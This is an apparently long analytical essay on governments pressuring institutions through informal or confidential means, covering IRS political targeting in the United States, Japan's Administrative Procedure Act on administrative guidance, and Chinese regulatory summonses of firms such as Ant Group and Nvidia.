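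The right to appeal has improved less than the publicity might suggest. A bank can challenge a refused application in court, but a long delay gives it little to challenge, as with the crypto pauses. Customers cannot enforce the order, since it creates no rights against the government or anyone else. Someone who loses an account can complain to an agency, but the agency may not pursue the complaint.

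The harm also falls on different people. A payday lender could lose its access to payments without hearing the case against it. A bank that officials press to keep a customer at least knows what they want, has lawyers, and can still close the account if it documents a financial or legal reason. The new pressure is therefore less unfair to its targets, even when the officials' motives are just as political.

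But a later Comptroller could easily use the same method for the opposite policy. They could keep the case-by-case review of applications, replace the bulletin's definition, and count loans to coal mines or gun makers against a bank that wants to merge.

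## Political use of confidential tax scrutiny in the United States

The IRS has scrutinized the right under one president and the left under another, and a banker has reason to fear a similar reversal under the next Comptroller. In 1961 the IRS began auditing right-wing organizations that President Kennedy had criticized. Eight years later, under President Nixon, it set up a secret unit to watch activists, many of them on the left. The comparison with banking is useful because Congress and inspectors general eventually read many of the files and had to decide whether officials had used a secret power against political opponents or had only run their office badly.

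The IRS can demand financial records without a judge's approval, and it decides whether a nonprofit is exempt from tax. It keeps its work confidential, so taxpayers under audit seldom learn why the agency chose them or whether it treats similar taxpayers the same way.

### Nixon's lists and the Special Service Staff

After a scandal over political influence, the IRS in 1952 moved control of investigations from Washington to its district offices. The district offices put most of their effort where experience showed that people underpaid, a practice called "balanced tax enforcement". The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), a Senate report on abuses by intelligence agencies, uses this practice as a benchmark. If a group gets more scrutiny than its tax problems explain, somebody has probably chosen it for another reason.

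The secret unit, the Special Service Staff, failed that test. The IRS created it in 1969 after members of Congress and the White House complained that the agency was too easy on activists. Its staff worked from lists of activists, some supplied by the FBI, and told district offices whom to examine. The committee concluded that headquarters had set up a separate unit partly because the districts would probably have resisted. By September 1970 the unit had compiled information on 1,025 organizations and 4,300 individuals, according to Time's *More Evidence*, and by 1973 it had files on about 3,000 organizations and 8,000 people. The organizations included the Ku Klux Klan, but also the Ford Foundation, the American Library Association, the Conservative Book Club and some 50 branches of the National Urban League.

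Tom Huston, a Nixon aide, wrote in a 1970 memo that the IRS could do by administrative action "what we cannot do in a courtroom".

Donald Alexander, who became commissioner in May 1973, abolished the unit that August. He told the Church Committee, in the IRS hearing published as *Intelligence Activities* (1975), that he acted after learning that a memo about watching rock festivals had come from his own headquarters. Time's *Stealth and Taxes* adds that the unit closed three days after the magazine disclosed its files.

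The White House also wanted audits of particular people. In 1971 its staff drew up lists of political enemies, and John Dean, the president's counsel, wrote a memo on how to use federal agencies against them. IRS commissioner Randolph Thrower asked to meet Nixon to warn him against bringing politics into the agency. The White House refused the meeting and soon forced him out. In September 1972 Dean gave Thrower's successor, Johnnie Walters, a list of hundreds of supporters of George McGovern, Nixon's Democratic opponent, and asked for investigations. Walters took the list to the Treasury Secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters then locked it in his safe. Congressional staff later found no evidence that the IRS had audited anyone because of the list.

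Despite the commissioners' refusals, the House Judiciary Committee approved a second article of impeachment against Nixon in July 1974. The article accused him of having "endeavored" to obtain confidential tax information and to have audits carried out in a discriminatory way. The committee treated the attempt as an abuse of power whether or not it succeeded. Nixon resigned before the full House voted.

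Thrower's record also shows the limits of relying on honest officials. He resisted political interference from the White House, but the Special Service Staff began and grew while he was commissioner, and he reported on its progress to Nixon's aides. An official may find it easier to refuse a list of names than a program with a respectable purpose, such as making sure extremists pay their taxes.

The Church Committee found that in an IRS operation against political corruption in Florida, an agent's informants collected details of politicians' sex lives and burglarized a candidate's office. It concluded that the IRS lost control of such projects whether their aims were right or wrong. This conclusion supports critics of bank supervision who blame secret discretion more than the people who hold it.

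### The laws of 1976 and 1998

Before 1976 the FBI could obtain tax returns without telling the IRS exactly why it wanted them. It used some of them to provoke audits of people whose lives it was trying to disrupt. Congress responded by rewriting section 6103 of the tax code, which now keeps returns and nearly everything the IRS learns in checking them confidential unless a statute permits disclosure. The president may still ask for a return, but must sign a written request that names the taxpayer and gives a reason. The FBI generally needs a judge's order to get someone's return for a case unrelated to tax.

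Section 7217, which Congress added in 1998, makes it a crime for the president, the vice president, their staffs or most cabinet members to ask the IRS, "directly or indirectly", to start or stop an audit or other investigation of a particular taxpayer. The ban does not apply to the Attorney General. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA).

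Dean's request to Walters would clearly violate section 7217 today. Huston's memo is a harder case, because he wrote that Nixon wanted the IRS to "move against leftist organizations" and did not name one in that sentence. A president who describes a category and lets the IRS identify the taxpayers in it may stay within the law.

### The "Tea Party" applications

The next major controversy began with applications for tax exemption. Unlike charities, "social welfare" organizations may take part in election campaigns as long as campaigning is not their primary activity, but the regulations did not explain how to measure that. Applications for social welfare status rose from 1,751 in fiscal year 2009 to 3,357 in 2012.

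In 2010, specialists in the IRS's Cincinnati office began picking out applicants for tax-exempt status with "Tea Party", "Patriots" or "9/12" in their names, terms common among conservative groups formed to oppose President Obama's policies. By June 2011 they were also looking for groups concerned with government debt or taxes, and for statements criticizing how the country was run. They sent these applications to a special team.

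TIGTA (2013) examined 296 of the team's cases. By December 17, 2012, the IRS had approved 108 and denied none. Applicants had withdrawn 28, and the other 160 had been open for 206 to 1,138 days. The average open case was 574 days old, while the IRS needed an average of 238 days to finish other applications that required extra information. The team had stopped work altogether for 13 months while it waited for advice from Washington, and the manager in charge thought it was still processing cases.

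The team asked 170 of the applicants for more information, and 98 of them received questions that the IRS later judged unnecessary. Some letters asked for donors' names, officers' party affiliations, or what people had discussed at meetings. The law let a charity sue if it had waited more than 270 days for a decision. At least 32 were eligible to sue by May 2012, but none had done so when the auditors finished their work the following February. Like banks, the applicants seldom challenged the agency that was still deciding their case.

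### Left-leaning search terms

The IRS had other lists. TIGTA's *Review of Selected Criteria Used to Identify Tax-Exempt Applications for Review* (2017) counts 259 search terms that the agency may have used between 2004 and 2013, most of them aimed at problems such as fraud or links to terrorism. The auditors studied 17 terms of interest to Congress and found 146 applications from politically active groups that the IRS had handled while the terms were in use. These are the results for six of the terms:

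| Search term | Applications | With unnecessary questions | Took more than two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 61 | 7 | 1 |
| Healthcare legislation | 16 | 1 | 6 |
| ACORN successors | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| We the People | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Emerge | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Occupy | 5 | 1 | 2 |

ACORN was a left-leaning network of community organizers that had disbanded. Members of Congress had accused it of tax violations, so the IRS had a more specific reason to scrutinize its successors than it had for the Tea Party groups. Emerge trains Democratic women to run for office.

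The table shows that conservative groups were not the only ones to suffer, but it does not show equal treatment. The IRS finished 53 of the 61 "Progressive" cases within a year. Judging only by the applicants' names, IRS staff estimated in July 2012 that about three quarters of the 199 social welfare cases with the special team were conservative and fewer than ten were liberal. Nobody has established what share of all politically active applicants were conservative in those years, so these figures do not measure bias exactly. The 2017 counts are also uncertain because the IRS had kept a list of cases for only one of the 17 terms, and the auditors could confirm that it had used the terms to select only 83 of the 146 applications.

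### Why the same facts looked like targeting and like clumsy triage

TIGTA told Congress that it had substantiated all three allegations against the IRS, the first being that the agency had "targeted specific groups". Nonprofit Quarterly's *Inspector General's Report on the IRS* argued that much of the press had misread the audit, and that the audit gave an even bleaker picture of how the agency operated. The disagreement depends partly on what "targeted" means. The IRS plainly chose groups by their names and opinions, but showing that it was trying to hurt them requires proof of motive.

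Those who saw clumsy triage could point out that the staff had too many applications and a vague rule, and that the staff said they used "Tea Party" as shorthand for any political case. About two thirds of the team's cases had none of the three listed names. The search was also better at finding political cases than its critics suggest. TIGTA found no sign of significant campaign activity in 91 of the 296 applications, but only 17 of those 91 came from groups with the listed names. This was roughly one in six of the named groups, compared with more than one in three of the others.

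But TIGTA also checked samples of social welfare applications that had not gone to the team. It estimated that the IRS had overlooked about 185 with signs of significant campaign activity, and none of those it found in the samples had a listed name. Even if the staff only wanted to save time, it was unfair that a Tea Party group could not avoid the special team when a group doing similar work under a blander name often could.

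The evidence about motive is mixed. When Lois Lerner, who directed the exempt organizations division, heard about the expanded criteria in June 2011, she ordered her staff to change them. The following January, the specialists went back to sorting groups by their policy positions without asking senior officials. Officials told TIGTA that nobody outside the IRS had influenced the criteria, but their denial is weak evidence on its own, and the auditors could not determine who had created the criteria.

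In 2015 a bipartisan Senate Finance Committee report found that IRS managers had failed to control the review of applications for tax-exempt status. In separate views, Republicans blamed political bias, including Lerner's, and Democrats blamed mismanagement. That October the Justice Department closed its criminal investigation without charges, saying it had found poor management but no evidence of a political motive that would support a prosecution. In September 2017, under President Trump, the department declined to reopen the case against Lerner. The second decision carries more weight because Trump's appointees had no political reason to protect her.

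A month later the government settled two lawsuits. In one, the IRS apologized to 41 conservative groups and admitted that it had been wrong to screen them by name or policy position. The government paid $3.5 million to settle the other, a class action for more than 400 groups. As in the FDIC's settlement with payday lenders, a new administration conceded wrongful treatment under its predecessor without proving why officials had behaved that way.

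Nixon's case was easier to judge because investigators had aides' memos and evidence of a special IRS unit that bypassed the district offices. In the 2013 controversy, investigators found neither a White House order nor a secret unit created at headquarters, so mismanagement is the better-supported explanation for how it began. Whatever the cause, some groups waited three years for an answer.

### Tax pressure in 2025 and 2026

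In April 2025 Trump suggested on social media that Harvard should lose its tax exemption, and in May he wrote that the government would take it away. The White House said that the IRS would act independently and that any inquiry had begun before his first post. Section 7217 forbids a president from requesting an investigation, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a public post was a request to the IRS, even though IRS employees could read it.

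That September, after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Trump signed a memorandum on political violence, NSPM-7, directing the IRS commissioner to make sure that no tax-exempt group was financing political violence or domestic terrorism. The civil liberties group FIRE reported in *IRS investigations raise new concerns about policing political speech* that the memorandum also listed "anti-capitalism" and "extremism on migration, race and gender" among the signs of such violence. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported plans to reorganize the IRS to make it easier to pursue left-leaning groups. A former IRS fraud counsel pointed out in *Knock-Knock*, published on Mondaq, that the agency's manual bars criminal investigators from opening a case because of political affiliation.

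The New York Times' *I.R.S. Opens Criminal Probes as Part of Trump's Pursuit of Left-Wing Groups* (2026) draws on the first six pages of an eight-page internal IRS memo. Talking Points Memo's *A Peek at What We Still Don't Know* reports that about a dozen IRS officials joined a task force at FBI headquarters. Between March and July 2026 the IRS opened at least four criminal investigations and referred at least four tax-exempt groups for possible audits. Officials also studied the payment records of people arrested at protests outside an immigration detention center in Newark, and of businesses they thought might be funding the protesters.

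The newspaper called the investigations the clearest sign yet that Trump had drawn the IRS into "enforcing his political agenda", as quoted in Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026). The arrangement resembles the Special Service Staff, since the White House demanded action against a political category and officials worked through a special group outside the usual structure. But the pages the newspaper saw do not identify the four targets, and FIRE accepts that some cases may involve real crimes. An IRS spokesman said the agency was investigating people and groups that might be funding terrorism or political violence. Without seeing the evidence used to open each case, outsiders cannot tell whether the IRS chose the targets for their conduct or their opinions.

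Existing laws cover little of this. Section 7217 applies to requests about particular taxpayers, but NSPM-7 gave the IRS only a category, and the section exempts the Attorney General, who oversees the FBI. Congress wrote section 6103 to stop the FBI from getting tax returns from the IRS, but it does less to stop the IRS from lending the FBI its investigators. It also offers little protection for the payment records, which came from subpoenas, or for nonprofits' annual filings, which are mostly public.

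Section 7217 would matter more if a senior official had named a group as a target. In August 2026 the New York Post reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the IRS might revoke the tax exemptions of the Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations. Common Dreams' *Tomorrow, It Could Be Any of Us* reports that two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock, cited the statute in a letter asking whether officials had recommended particular targets. Because the senators are in the minority, they cannot force an answer. The Justice Department, which answers to the president, would have to bring any prosecution.

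Ordinary procedure has so far been a stronger obstacle. To revoke a group's tax exemption, the IRS normally has to audit the group and give it formal notice, and the group can then go to court. Officials discussed a faster process for groups whose leaders had been indicted, but the agency's lawyers raised concerns and it has not adopted the process, according to Freedom Bunker's *Internal Memo Reveals What Trump's IRS Has Been Doing To Left-Wing Groups* (2026).

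The White House may have found a way around those steps. In November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were preparing an executive order based on section 501(p), which suspends the tax exemption of any organization the government designates as terrorist. The government has used the section against charities it linked to foreign terrorism. The UnPopulist's *Trump Eyes an Executive Order to Brand Nonprofits as Terrorist Organizations*, a hostile commentary that quotes the report, objects that a group would have to prove in court, after losing its exemption, that it had no terrorist ties, possibly against classified evidence.

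## Japan's attempt to limit informal guidance by statute

US law forbids certain officials to request a tax audit of a particular person, but no comparable statute governs the private requests that regulators make of companies. Japan has had such a statute, the Administrative Procedure Act, since October 1994. It covers administrative guidance (*gyosei shido*), an agency's non-binding request that a firm act or refrain from acting. Officials must treat compliance as voluntary, may not punish a refusal, and must generally put the request in writing if the firm asks. Some remedies proposed for US bank supervision resemble these rules, so how well the rules have worked in Japan is relevant to those proposals.

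### How ministries got their way by asking

After the Second World War, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) oversaw most of Japanese manufacturing, and the Ministry of Finance oversaw the banks. Officials often asked firms to cut output, merge or postpone an investment when no law let them order it. On the usual account, firms complied because the ministry also controlled something they needed, such as a license, an import quota or foreign currency. An American bank with a branch application pending has the same reason to comply with its examiner's informal requests.

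The Bank of Japan used informal guidance to control lending, telling each large bank every quarter how much it could increase its loans. No statute gave it this power. But during the postwar boom the large banks lent more than they collected in deposits and relied on cheap central bank credit, which the Bank of Japan could reduce if they exceeded their limits. Economists disagree about how much this practice, called window guidance, restrained total lending, since borrowers could turn to lenders outside the system. The Bank of Japan ended it in 1991. Chinese regulators later adopted the term for their own unpublished instructions.

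### Sumitomo Metal's refusal in 1965

The best-known test of MITI's power came when demand for steel fell in 1965. That July the six largest steelmakers agreed to hold production at 90 percent of an earlier level and asked MITI to back the agreement. One of them, Sumitomo Metal, had invested heavily in new plant and exported more than the others, so it wanted exports left out of its quota. In November it announced that it would stop cooperating. MITI's vice-minister, Shigeru Sahashi, said publicly that the ministry would restrict Sumitomo's imports of the coking coal it needed to make steel. Sumitomo threatened to sue.

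Miwa and Ramseyer (2002), in *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?*, concluded from newspapers of the time that Sumitomo won the dispute, although most accounts say that it gave in and that its president visited his rivals to promise cooperation. MITI never carried out its threat, and allotted the company all the coal it needed for its quota. Sumitomo wanted to produce about 10 percent more than its quota, and it had two months' supply of coal in reserve, enough to cover the difference for twenty months. The two sides settled in January 1966. Sumitomo had exceeded its quota by 88,000 tons, and the industry agreed to overlook the 55,000 tons it had exported. That August the company said it would ignore the limits again if they continued into October, and MITI dropped them.

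Miwa and Ramseyer wrote to debunk the idea that bureaucrats ran Japan's economy, but the terms of the settlement do support them. Sumitomo compromised more than they suggest, though, because it still had to subtract the other 33,000 tons from its next quota. Sumitomo was also one of the country's largest companies, with stocks of coal and national press attention. A small firm that received the same request by telephone would have had much less bargaining power.

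It is also unclear whose purpose the guidance served, because the steelmakers had designed the production limits themselves and MITI was helping five of them discipline the sixth.

### What the courts allowed

Judges began to restrict these methods long before the legislature did. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court held that MITI had acted illegally when it refused to let exporters ship industrial equipment to trade fairs in China. The ministry wanted to respect an American-led embargo, but the court ruled that the law on foreign trade let it consider only direct economic effects when licensing exports.

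The oil cartel case showed that obeying a ministry could also lead to prosecution. When Arab countries cut their oil exports in the early 1970s, Japanese refiners agreed on output and prices, and MITI helped them carry out the agreement. Prosecutors charged them with breaking antitrust law, and in February 1984 the Supreme Court upheld most of the convictions for price fixing. The refiners had started the scheme, so the ministry's help did not excuse them. But the court accepted that officials may guide prices even without a specific statute if circumstances require it, their methods are reasonable and the result does not conflict with the basic aims of antitrust law. Miwa and Ramseyer therefore go too far when they conclude that following MITI's instructions was a crime.

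In July 1985 the Supreme Court ruled on a permit that Tokyo officials had withheld while they urged a developer to settle a dispute with his neighbors. It held that officials may delay a decision as long as the applicant is willing to negotiate. Once he clearly and seriously refuses, they must decide his application, except in unusual circumstances, and they may owe him damages for further delay. The ruling does not protect a developer who gives in to the pressure.

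Musashino, a suburb of Tokyo, asked builders of apartment blocks to contribute money for the schools that their new residents would crowd, and it refused water to builders who would not cooperate. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld a former mayor's criminal conviction for refusing the water. In February 1993 it ruled that the city had gone beyond a voluntary request, and that a developer who had paid could seek his money back. The developer could prove the pressure because the city had published its guidelines and had already refused water to others. A bank that drops a customer after an examiner privately suggests it seldom has evidence of that kind.

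### What the 1993 Act requires

The legislature passed the Act nine months after the Musashino ruling. These are its main rules on guidance, from Japanese Law Translation's *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993):

| Article | Duty of officials | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Stay within the agency's duties, rely on voluntary cooperation and never disadvantage a firm for refusing | The firm has to show why officials treated it badly |
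| 33 | Stop pressing an applicant to change or withdraw an application once he has refused, if continuing would obstruct his rights | He has to refuse openly |
| 34 | Never force compliance by hinting at a licensing power they cannot or do not intend to use | It covers only bluffs |
| 35 | State the purpose, the content and who is responsible, and put these in writing on request | They may decline if writing would cause "special hindrance" to their work |
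| 36 | Publish guidelines before making the same request of many firms | The same exception applies |

Article 33 largely writes the 1985 ruling into statute. Article 35 was newer and addresses the problem of unrecorded remarks by officials. A firm that asks for a document learns whether the official speaks for his agency and gets something to show a lawyer. An official who knows he may have to sign his request may also hesitate to make it.

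The Act sets no penalty for officials who break these rules. It also exempts guidance from local governments, so it would not have covered Musashino. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which oversees the Act, therefore left guidance out when it surveyed local governments for its *Survey on the Enforcement of the Administrative Procedure Act* (2018). Most local governments have adopted similar rules of their own.

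Under a 2014 amendment that took effect in April 2015, officials who mention a licensing power while giving guidance must state the legal provision, its requirements and why they think the case meets them. A firm may also ask an agency in writing to stop guidance it considers unlawful. The agency must investigate and, if the firm is right, stop the guidance or take other suitable steps.

But the right to ask an agency to stop applies only to guidance that a statute provides for and that seeks to correct a violation of law. No statute provided for MITI's steel limits, and Sumitomo broke no law by exceeding them, so the company could not have used the amendment. If Japan's rule applied in the United States, a bank whose examiner disliked a lawful customer could not use it either. The amendment leaves out the requests with the weakest legal basis, and the agency that made the request decides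 whether it was lawful.

### How often firms ask for a document

At first, hardly anyone used the right to have an agency put its request in writing. The ministry's *Survey on the Enforcement of the Administrative Procedure Act* (2001) found that the agencies it covered had issued four such documents from fiscal 1997 through fiscal 1999. In fiscal 1999 alone, the same agencies carried out more than 10,800 procedures to hear from people before taking formal action against them.

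The ministry's later *Survey on the Enforcement of the Administrative Procedure Act* (2006) counted 43 documents for fiscal 2002 to 2004, of which 33 concerned the telecommunications business law. The financial regulator and MITI's successor issued none, although their predecessors had been famous for guidance. A summary of the survey published in 2010 reports 1,137 documents from nine ministries in fiscal 2009 alone, without explaining the increase. The ministry had changed which regional offices it surveyed, from a group serving Kagawa and Fukuoka to one serving Tokyo, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Much of the rise could also have come from a few offices that began to hand out a standard form. Nobody counts spoken requests, so the share that firms asked to see in writing cannot be calculated for any year.

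For their *Report on the Enforcement and Operation of the Administrative Procedure Act* (2004), the ministry's inspectors looked into why few firms had at first asked for a document. Some firms said they would have asked if they had known they could. Others knew but were reluctant because they feared spoiling their relations with the agency. Some firms had followed guidance they disagreed with because they thought they would otherwise be refused a license.

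Many people whose work involved the Act did not know its provisions. The ministry surveyed licensing staff at 1,029 companies, and 373 replied. More than half of those who replied did not know that agencies had to set standards for judging applications, and 71 percent did not know that agencies were supposed to set normal processing times. The inspectors also found that some officials who handled licenses and gave guidance did not know about the right to a document.

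Some officials understood the Act and deliberately avoided it. They told the inspectors that they did not disclose that a request was guidance, because a firm that knew compliance was voluntary might refuse and thwart the agency's aim. This is more troubling than ignorance of the Act, which training can correct. A firm cannot use its rights over guidance if it believes it has received an order.

Firms have also made little use of a procedure that lets them ask an agency in writing whether a planned activity would break a particular law. The agency publishes the question and its answer. According to the ministry's *Survey on the Enforcement of the Administrative Procedure Act* (2017), agencies received 91 such questions from fiscal 2009 to 2015, including 25 at the financial regulator. Firms may avoid the procedure because they fear the regulator, or because they want to keep their business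 plans from competitors.

### Deregulation and the financial reforms of 1998

The ministries lost much of their power over firms for reasons unrelated to the Act. Miwa and Ramseyer report that the share of imports free of restrictions rose from 44 percent in 1960 to 92 percent in 1963. MITI therefore had few other imports it could withhold by the time it threatened Sumitomo. Large companies later learned to raise money abroad and on the bond market, so they depended less on banks and on the officials who guided the banks.

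Finance changed most in 1998. For decades the Ministry of Finance had privately pressed strong banks to rescue weak ones, but large failures in November 1997 showed that this could not continue. In January 1998 prosecutors arrested two of the ministry's bank inspectors on suspicion of accepting lavish entertainment from banks they examined. That year the government moved bank supervision to a new agency, let firms make most foreign exchange transactions without prior approval, and began using banks' capital ratios to determine when supervisors would issue formal orders. Supervisors kept considerable discretion, but they had fewer favors to trade and a published standard for their most serious decisions.

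These reforms probably did more than the right to a document, which firms had used only a handful of times by then. The Act may still have helped in ways that weren't counted, for example if a manager refused a request because he knew the law was on his side.

Japanese officials still rely on requests. In May 2011, after the Fukushima nuclear accident, Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Chubu Electric to shut down its Hamaoka nuclear plant. He had no legal power to order the shutdown, but the company agreed within days. In March 2024, after a data leak at the company that runs the messaging app LINE, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications asked the company to review its capital ties with Naver, a South Korean technology company. The ministry made this request in writing and published it. South Korea objected, and the ministry did not press the matter further after the company replied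 in July that it could not change its ownership in the short term.

The example closest to debanking comes from July 2021, when the government was asking restaurants to stop serving alcohol because of COVID-19. Yasutoshi Nishimura, the minister in charge of the pandemic response, said the government would ask banks to urge restaurants that kept serving it to comply. A restaurant that owed its bank money would have had good reason to worry. The public was outraged, and the government dropped the idea the next day. If officials had asked each bank privately, the restaurants might never have heard of the request.

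### Asking for a document from a feared regulator

Miwa and Ramseyer argue that a firm can ignore informal guidance, because officials who want to enforce it must then take a formal step that a court can review. This works when officials need such a step, but it works badly when the firm is waiting for a decision, because officials can punish it by doing nothing. The 1985 ruling lets the firm claim damages, but only after it has openly refused to comply and endured the delay.

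A right to a written request has a similar flaw, because a firm that uses it shows that it distrusts the examiner. If the bank president in the case of the fireworks dealer had this right, she could ask the examiner to write down that he would not want the dealer on his books, and he might well withdraw the remark. But she has a branch application pending and expects to see him again next year. Article 32 would forbid retaliation, but if the branch were then delayed, she could hardly prove that the cause was retaliation and not a busy office.

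Some Japanese agencies avoid this problem by routinely giving guidance in writing. Firms then do not risk an official's resentment by asking for a document, and those unaware that they can ask still receive one. Routine written guidance would suit bank supervision better than a right to request it, though an examiner could still call a remark a casual opinion and write nothing down.

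## China's use of summonses and unwritten instructions to control technology firms

Chinese rules already require officials to record some of the meetings at which they press companies. But a company may not refuse to attend, and officials don't have to tell it that compliance is voluntary. Officials routinely use two informal methods, the regulatory summons (*yuetan*) and window guidance. A summons is an interview at which regulators tell a firm to correct its conduct. Window guidance concerned bank lending in Japan, but in China it also covers companies' purchases and business plans.

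### What happens at a summons

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Interview of Entities Providing Internet News Information Services* (2015) set the basic rules for interviewing internet companies. Officials can call in a company over serious violations to warn it, point out problems or order it to correct them. The agency (CAC) regulates the Chinese internet, including what chatbots may say. It tried out such interviews before it wrote the rules, according to MLex's *China's Internet regulator publishes rules on handling online news service providers* (2015). That February and April it called in executives of NetEase and Sina, two of the country's largest web portals, for what the Independent Chinese PEN Center's *China's New Internet Rules Raise Questions Over Role of Agency* describes as "tea", a word Chinese dissidents also use for a visit from the police.

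*Errant portals will face warning* (Su, 2015) reported that at least two officers must attend and record the meeting. The record then goes into the company's annual inspection file. A company that does not make the corrections may face heavy fines, lose its license or have to close, according to Chinascope's *China Tightens Internet Censorship by Interviewing Internet Companies*.

Officials call the next stage "rectification". The company usually accepts the criticism in public, removes the offending content or product and reports back to the regulator, which decides when the company has done enough. Employees can be disciplined too. When the CAC summoned the news platform Toutiao and the browser company UCWeb in September 2025, it said the penalties included "strict disciplinary actions against responsible personnel", according to Insurance Journal's *Chinese Regulator Summons ByteDance,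 Alibaba's Platforms Over Content Violations* (2025).

Later laws extended the practice. Under the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in 2017, authorities at the provincial level or above may call in the head of a network operator when they find a significant security risk, and the operator must fix it. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021, grant similar powers, as does a 2022 amendment to the Anti-Monopoly Law. Regulators of tourism, pollution and public security also summon companies.

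Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that Chinese law typically does not treat a summons as an administrative penalty. A company facing a penalty is entitled to notice and a chance to respond, and it can sue. Chinese courts generally will not hear a challenge to non-binding guidance, and lawyers disagree about whether a summons counts as such guidance. In practice, a company can seldom contest the regulator's complaint until a formal penalty follows. An American bank has much the same difficulty contesting an examiner's remark, although the bank may at least ignore it.

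### Announced summonses and window guidance

Officials choose whether to announce a summons. On June 11, 2026, a week before a big online shopping festival, Beijing's market regulator announced that it had summoned five e-commerce platforms. It listed their faults one by one, according to Global Times' *Major e-commerce platforms in China summoned by market regulator* (2026). Pinduoduo, for example, had advertised a "10 billion yuan subsidy" and could not produce documents to support it. An announcement like this warns shoppers and competitors as well as the companies summoned. It also gives outsiders a specific accusation to check, unlike an American bank's vague closure letter.

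Officials have more reason to avoid publicity when they have not settled on a policy or when a foreign government might object to it. They can then use window guidance, which leaves much less evidence than a summons. They may give it by telephone or in a closed meeting, without citing a law or accusing anyone of breaking one. It often concerns what a whole industry should do next, whereas a summons usually concerns one company's past conduct. China's central bank relied on window guidance to steer lending after abandoning fixed credit quotas in 1998.

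The two methods overlap because officials also give unpublished instructions at mandatory meetings. Some instructions given at meetings are public, however. In December 2026 the broadcasting regulator told micro-drama platforms to stop paying people to watch and to give less prominence to stories about domineering bosses and time travel. The state news agency published the details, which allowed City News Service to report them in *China Orders End to Cash Rewards for Watching Micro-Dramas*.

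### Ant Group

The most famous summons stopped what would have been the largest stock market listing in history. Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, also controlled Ant Group, which ran the payment app Alipay and arranged loans through it. Alipay had about a billion users. On October 21, 2020, the securities regulator gave final approval for Ant to sell shares in Shanghai. Ant planned to raise more than $34 billion there and in Hong Kong and begin trading on November 5.

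On October 24, at a conference in Shanghai attended by senior officials, Ma said that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality and that regulators were stifling innovation. On November 2, the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned him and two of Ant's top executives. The same day, regulators published draft rules that would require online lenders to provide at least 30 percent of the money for loans they made jointly with banks.

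The Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing on November 3, and Ant halted its Hong Kong share sale. The exchange cited the summons and regulatory changes that might disqualify Ant from listing. The meeting was not legally a penalty, but it became grounds for a decision that cost Ant $34 billion in new capital. Shares in Alibaba, which owned a third of Ant, fell about 8 percent in New York that day.

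Regulators summoned Ant again in December and the following April. They told it to separate its payment app from its loans and to become a financial holding company, which would put it under rules like those for banks. In January 2023 Ma gave up control, and his share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6 percent. Ant learned the size of its penalty that July, after two years and eight months under correction. Regulators fined it 7.1 billion yuan, nearly $1 billion, and said the big platforms had corrected most of the serious problems in their financial businesses.

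The regulators had a good prudential argument. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept only about 2 percent of its lending on its own books, so banks and other investors would bear nearly all the losses if borrowers defaulted. But the regulators already knew this when they approved the listing on October 21. The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed Chinese officials, that President Xi Jinping personally decided to stop the listing after Ma's speech angered him. The dates fit that account, but they would also fit a dispute among regulators in which the speech helped the stricter side win. Either way, the speech probably determined the timing, and the danger of Ant's loans explains much of what regulators demanded afterwards.

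### The 34 platform companies

On April 10, 2021, the national market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for forcing merchants to sell only on its platforms. Three days later, together with the CAC and the tax authority, it called in 34 internet companies, including Tencent, ByteDance and Meituan. Officials told them to learn from Alibaba's example, inspect themselves and correct any violations within a month. Each company also had to promise publicly to obey the law, and the regulator published the promises over the next few days.

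The regulator called this an "administrative guidance meeting". Japanese law uses "administrative guidance" for voluntary requests, but nobody at this meeting could have thought compliance was voluntary. Regulators could get the 34 companies to change without proving a case against any of them, and could still punish one later. That October they fined Meituan 3.4 billion yuan for conduct like Alibaba's.

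### AI chips

Chinese officials have used both methods to influence which foreign AI chips companies buy. The American company Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with US export limits. On July 31, 2025, soon after the US government let sales resume, the CAC announced that it had summoned Nvidia. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks", meaning that somebody might track the chips or switch them off remotely. China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) noted that some US lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking technology. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors. The CAC did not publish evidence of one when it announced the summons.

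The instructions to Chinese buyers were private, and almost everything outsiders know about them comes from unnamed sources. On January 7, 2026, The Information reported that Beijing had asked some technology companies to halt orders for the H200, a much more powerful Nvidia chip that President Trump had agreed to let China buy. Officials wanted to prevent stockpiling while they decided on a policy, according to CNA's *China asks tech firms to halt orders for Nvidia's H200 chips*. The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry* reported that one idea was to require buyers to purchase a certain share of Chinese chips as well.

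The following Tuesday, officials summoned companies and told them not to buy the H200 "unless necessary", according to people who spoke to Reuters. The officials gave no reasons and did not say whether the ban was permanent. Customs officers heard that week that the chips could not enter the country. One of Reuters' sources said the wording was "so severe that it is basically a ban for now". Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of the chips at about $27,000 each, according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia's H200 Chips*, so the instructions held up orders worth roughly $54 billion.

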